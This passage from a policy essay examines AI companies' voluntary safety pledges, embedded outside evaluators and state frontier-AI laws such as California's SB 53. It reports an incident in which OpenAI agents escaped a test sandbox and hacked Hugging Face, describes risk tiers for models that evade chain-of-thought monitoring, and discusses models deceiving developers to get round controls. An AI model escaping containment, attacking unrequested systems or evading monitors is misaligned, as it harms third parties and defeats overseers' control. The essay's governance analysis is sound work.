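Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

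These scores are seriously limited because Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that companies had published themselves. A company that kept a promise in private scored zero, just like one that broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish such evidence. The limitation matters most for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Nvidia's zero, for example, doesn't show that its weights are unprotected. Wang and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something on the subject, so other companies probably could too.

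Some scores are also misleading because the same promises applied to very different businesses. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because many make no audio or images and got the points automatically. Others lost points for not describing how they protect model weights, although they mostly don't develop models.

The public reporting commitment is a fairer test because companies did promise to publish that information. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. But OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed two of the commitment's seven indicators, those on reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

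In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarize the results as showing progress on testing and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on public reporting and information sharing. The companies had good reason to mention any good work they hadn't published, so the low scores are less likely to be just a product of the method.

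A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

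### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral, the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that level. The companies also agreed to be open about how they put their frameworks into practice, except where this would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. No organisation was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

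About a dozen of the 20 companies had published something by the summit or soon after it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before they signed, so the pledge can't have caused their first frameworks. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in the first days of February 2025, right before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge, and it is probably the best evidence that a voluntary promise has led AI companies to publish something.

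The pledge had less effect on the companies that cared least about it. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. xAI met it with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It published the revision in August 2025, about three months late.

The frameworks also differed widely in how specific they were. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described particular capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Cohere wrote mostly about risks to its business customers. xAI's draft didn't properly explain how the company would choose its safeguards. All of these counted as published frameworks because the Seoul text let companies set their own thresholds.

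Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a document by a certain date, but found it much harder to check whether the company was keeping its promise to be open afterwards. British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by publishing the Gemini 2.5 model card late. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### The White House accord of 2026

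On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up for their frontier models:

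1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

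None of the four layers includes a duty to publish. An auditor could report a serious failure to the board, and the company could still fully comply with the accord without telling the public or the government.

The accord has no legal force either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference that leaves tougher federal rules possible.

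The accord improves on the earlier promises in one way, by calling for an outsider to check whether a company's controls work. Whether the public learns anything from the check depends on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord asks for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do it too.

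Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and hopes to do more of this work, argues that testing shortly before release could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

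Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the private information and tell the public what they conclude.

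OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Each evaluator gets the access it needs for a particular assessment, rather than the general access an employee would have. METR's first assessment, for example, focuses on a single large training run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

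OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and they may well do so. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can cite whichever is easier to keep.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may then disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depend heavily on the redacted information.

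Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with OpenAI's staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks. But when an employee knows about a problem that nobody wrote down, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

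Under both arrangements, the company can't easily suppress an unwelcome verdict, but it can keep readers from seeing why the evaluator reached it.

### What have the evaluators published so far?

METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk claims well before it had a team in the company's offices. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the company's redactions "justified on balance". In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

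METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. An outside reviewer who can publish criticism seems able to get a company to improve a document it had already released.

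The most important results so far came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they were quite uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

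METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

This is a big change from October 2025, when METR considered the redactions justified. It doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive, since an explanation of why a company's research is speeding up is much more useful to rivals than an explanation of why its models are unlikely to sabotage it.

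According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The study began in August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so METR might have published much of it anyway.

On the same day, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

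Comparing the public and private versions of that risk report may be the best argument for giving evaluators access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

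Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the company's own analysis supported. They could discover this only through an outsider who had read both versions.

### Are these evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to refuse the job. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

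METR has some protection against financial pressure. It relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. It has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which is decent evidence that it is willing to criticize the company. But those findings don't show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product or a sale of shares.

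Even a perfectly independent evaluator might not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the public needs to see evidence as well as verdicts, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply standards that other accountants know, but someone assessing the risk of losing control of AI has to rely much more on judgment, which outsiders can't evaluate without seeing its basis.

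The November study supports Cotra's point. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who could not see the redacted evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

### Which promises have companies weakened?

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

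Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise from the original 2023 version not to train models beyond certain levels of capability unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes the revision more blandly, as an update "to reflect our current understanding of AI".

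In both cases the company cited competition, gave itself more freedom, and promised to be open about how it used that freedom. OpenAI said it would announce any relaxation of its safeguards, and Anthropic said it would publish a risk report every three to six months explaining its decisions about whether to continue developing and releasing its models.

Those reports have been more than a token replacement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was skeptical at first but changed his mind because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His praise assumes that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's later comparison of the public and private versions suggests a little caution about that assumption, at least when Anthropic summarizes its own uncertain estimates.

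Companies can also stop helpful practices that they never clearly promised to continue. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that had tested its models. In September, it declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Three days later, Amodei promised outside evaluators more access than they had ever had. A company that can choose its evaluators can give one access while refusing another.

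### Are pledges empty, or do they become law?

The case that voluntary promises are empty is fairly strong. Companies write or negotiate the promises themselves, face no penalty for breaking them and can change them when competition gets harder. A pledge can also make new laws seem less necessary. After the 2026 accord, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start".

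Some promises seem to have shaped later rules. Anthropic voluntarily published its first safety framework in 2023, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 other companies promised to write their own. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice now build on the same idea. By the time lawmakers considered requiring frameworks, several companies had shown that they could publish one without obvious damage to their business, so they would have had difficulty arguing that a legal duty was unworkable.

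The pledges may not have caused the laws. Legislators might have written a similar requirement anyway, or chosen it because companies already met it and wouldn't strongly oppose it. In the second case, the law would mostly affect companies that had never made the promise or hadn't kept it. It would also make the promise harder to withdraw. Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time, but its Frontier Compliance Framework has to keep meeting the law.

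Embedded evaluators could also become a legal requirement. Amodei's second essay proposes that Congress require them, and he wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A legal requirement would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer end the arrangement whenever it became uncomfortable. It wouldn't help much with redactions unless it also specified who decides them. Under the current terms, a company decides whether evidence is too sensitive to publish, even when sharing it would embarrass the company or lose it an advantage. A regulator or another neutral party could decide instead, after seeing the evidence in confidence.

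## What do US laws require, and what did companies publish once they applied?

California was the first US state to turn frontier developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply a year later. The leading developers were already publishing most of what SB 53 requires. The law mainly adds confidential reports to the authorities and penalties for companies that break their own safety policies.

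### Which companies and risks does SB 53 cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about 300 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. This count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only a few companies currently meet both thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), though the number could grow quickly by 2030.

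Outsiders may struggle to tell whether SB 53 covers a particular model, because the leading developers don't publish how much computation they use and the law doesn't require them to. California's Department of Technology must review the law's thresholds every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is above them.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a company to disclose that its chatbot gives bad medical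 advice, even if that advice harms many people. It also doesn't cover training data, which is the subject of a separate California law.

### What do companies have to disclose, and to whom?

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; changes and reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | On or before release | The public |
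| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The state, in confidence |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

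The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must then follow its framework. Lawmakers didn't set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough.

The basic facts include the model's release date, the languages it supports and a way to contact the developer. The summaries that large developers add are more useful because they have to include the results of risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can put all of this in its system card.

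Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This is the law's most direct rule on accuracy. A company could publish a long, misleading system card and still satisfy every other publication duty.

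Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have some duties but face no fine for ignoring them. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the damage to its reputation would probably cost it more.

The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents with the companies' names removed, so the public may learn roughly how many serious incidents developers reported. The yearly report doesn't have to cover the summaries about internal use.

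A large developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it described, so it can't avoid bad results by skipping tests altogether, though it still chooses which tests to run.

### What do New York and Illinois add?

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that, after pressure from the technology industry, the final text required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed that summer. The governor signed the amendment finalizing the act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

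| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

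The difference in reporting deadlines is bigger than it looks because the two periods can start at different times. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) starts the 72 hours once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start when the company discovers it. If staff saw strong signs of an incident on 1 March but didn't confirm it until 10 March, the New York report would be due by 4 March, but the company could argue that the California report wasn't due until 25 March.

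New York's law also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects in its framework, a phrase that California's law does not include. The office that enforces New York's law can add duties without new legislation, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these could include further publication requirements. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state every two years and help pay for the office.

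Illinois's main addition is the audit. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed sets out how it works:

1. A large developer hires an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and which has none in the developer. It can't make the payment depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees whatever it reasonably needs, including the original versions of documents that the company redacted. The company can restrict copying and note-taking.
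3. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

This gives the public more than the White House accord of 2026, under which auditors report only to the board. But the company still decides what to redact, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework rather than whether the framework is adequate. The Senate's text also delays the requirement to publish a framework until January 2028, which matters little for companies that already publish one under California law.

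An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote. New York dropped its own audit requirement after what CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls fierce opposition in *Toward a Federal Framework*. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

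Illinois lawmakers had also considered offering legal protection in exchange for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That protection could be worth far more to a company than avoiding a $1 million fine, but it would also have weakened the company's financial reason to prevent those harms.

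The three laws may matter well beyond their own states. Lawmakers estimate that those states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. A framework that a company publishes to comply with California's law is also available to people elsewhere.

### Did companies publish anything new?

If lawmakers mostly wrote existing practice into law, the law would probably change little for the companies whose practice they copied. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for SB 53 are consistent with this.

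Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before California's law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by models and loss of control, as well as how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025), the company writes that much of this reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", citing its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards.

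OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. The company already had its Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal duties. It also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice.

OpenAI's clearest addition is a set of three risk tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A Tier 2 model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its chain of thought. Nobody can reliably rule out that a Tier 3 model is evading human control. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but says its approach is still exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

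System cards have changed less. Both companies published them before 2026, and SB 53 lets them use the cards to comply. The law could still improve the timing, because a large developer that publishes a frontier model's card weeks after release, as Google and xAI did in 2025, now risks a penalty. Those two companies had already become more punctual before the law took effect.

If a model is above the computing threshold, a company can no longer avoid publishing a card just by saying that the model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Companies have more freedom with updates, because the law covers "substantially modified" models and each company explains in its own framework how it decides which ones qualify.

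SB 53 can't have caused the leading American developers' first safety frameworks, which date from February 2025 or earlier, but it did give the public a new right to be told about changes. Anthropic argues that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. That is accurate, but a company can still weaken its framework openly if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

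The voluntary policies are easier to change. The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had said in December 2025 that this policy would stay voluntary and could differ from what regulators require.

Most of the new information therefore goes to the authorities. California should now receive regular summaries of the risks from models used inside companies, which it would have had no right to before.

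### What has the Midas Project accused OpenAI of?

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

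OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report it published with the model.

OpenAI's case has two weaknesses. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own staff. It also explained its reading of the rule only when it released the model that depended on that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

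SB 53 may have made the late clarification less risky, because it gives companies 30 days to publish a material change to their frameworks. On a plain reading, a company could change a rule, release a model under the new rule and tell the public weeks later. OpenAI maintained that it was explaining the rule rather than changing it.

The second complaint came in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI broke the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI had published its risk tiers in May but hadn't assigned any to Astra, GPT-5.6 or the GPT-5.6 preview. It assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation.

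OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The complaint is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI never set tiers for that risk. For cyberattacks, the omission seems mostly formal. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and its description of what the model can do closely matches Tier 3 in the newer framework, so a careful reader could work out the tier.

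Nobody can do the same for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which matters because a Tier 2 model can evade such monitoring. But OpenAI didn't say whether it thinks the test results put Astra in Tier 2.

Whether this broke the law depends largely on OpenAI's qualification that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results of its assessments. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the alignment results in the card are that summary, but this would leave the tiers with very little purpose.

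In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Such confidentiality is normal, but it may leave other companies unsure for months how strictly California interprets the law.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

SB 53 lets a company write its own safety rules and penalizes it for breaking them, which gives it a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard for this reason. A company can adopt almost any safety plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

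OpenAI's framework has a lot of wording that would be hard to enforce. The company "may" obtain input from outside experts. The tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement. OpenAI won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

The firmer promises are mostly about procedure. For example, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days, but SB 53 sets similar deadlines anyway. The company's lawyers oversee the updates. This is what one would expect if OpenAI wrote the document mainly to limit its legal exposure.

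The risk of fines may also help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for the law and a separate voluntary policy that they describe as going further in places. A company can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine. The companies also have a reason for separate documents that is unrelated to fines, since the legal definitions of risk differ from the ones they developed themselves. The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it bans any misleading statement a company makes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

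But a company that cared only about avoiding penalties wouldn't have published tiers for loss of control. OpenAI's tiers are specific enough for a watchdog to notice when they are missing, and they led directly to the second complaint. The European code, customers and critics all give companies some reason to be specific. The two complaints could still make other developers more careful about what they put in writing.

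Companies therefore have an incentive to be vague, but one company's framework isn't enough to judge how strong it is. A fairer test would be to check whether the promises that led to complaints remain after several revisions of the same companies' frameworks. If OpenAI's next version has no tiers for loss of control, that would be strong evidence that the incentive affects what companies promise.

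States could also reduce the incentive. New York's requirement for detail makes it harder to comply with a list of good intentions. Illinois's audits probably won't help as much, because a vague framework is easy to pass an audit on. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice. (Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.)

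### Why did OpenAI ask for a stronger law?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems and compromising confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

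The simplest explanation is that OpenAI learned from an incident a month earlier, when its models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The proposal closely matches what went wrong. But the incident can't explain the whole change. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June, before the hack, and that would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. OpenAI also backed the stronger New York and Illinois laws.

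OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one set of rules it helped write to many different ones. That preference explains OpenAI's support for similar state laws better than it explains the request to go beyond them.

Another possibility is that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned the governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but young ones often couldn't. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law would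 do little to keep start-ups out unless it covered more companies.

The theory is more plausible for large rivals. OpenAI had already delayed research and spent heavily on new security controls after the hack. A law that made Google, Anthropic and xAI do the same would cost OpenAI relatively little and remove a competitive disadvantage. A company that sincerely wanted to be careful would have the same reason to want its rivals bound by the rule, so the motive isn't necessarily cynical.

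The request may also have been good publicity. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit pointed out that it let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them. OpenAI risked little by asking, because California's legislature had only days left in its session to act. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models this way without a law.

These explanations are compatible, and Kimura thinks the rules could both protect OpenAI and be necessary. For disclosure, the content of the request matters more than the motive. The request mostly covered what companies should monitor and protect, and the public learns nothing from monitoring unless companies must also report what they find.

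### What can companies still keep to themselves?

The Hugging Face hack showed how much SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the broadcaster explains that the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That is true of three of the four types of incident in the law:

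- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't require any harm, but it excludes tests designed to bring out this kind of deception. KQED writes that the law therefore excludes the evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not whether a model would deceive OpenAI. It is harder to say whether breaking out through a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer, and whether it showed enough extra risk. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, but a company that preferred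 to keep quiet would have a decent argument that the law didn't require it to report.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply only to particular consequences. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may not have to tell anyone if there was no breach and no one was harmed.

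The public also learns little about the models that companies use internally, sometimes long before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of both the law and the European code.

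They propose questions that a useful disclosure would answer. How long do the models work without a person steering them? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? How many employees have access? Has the company tested whether a model could fool the systems that monitor it? Two developers could both report that they had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, even if their answers to these questions were very different.

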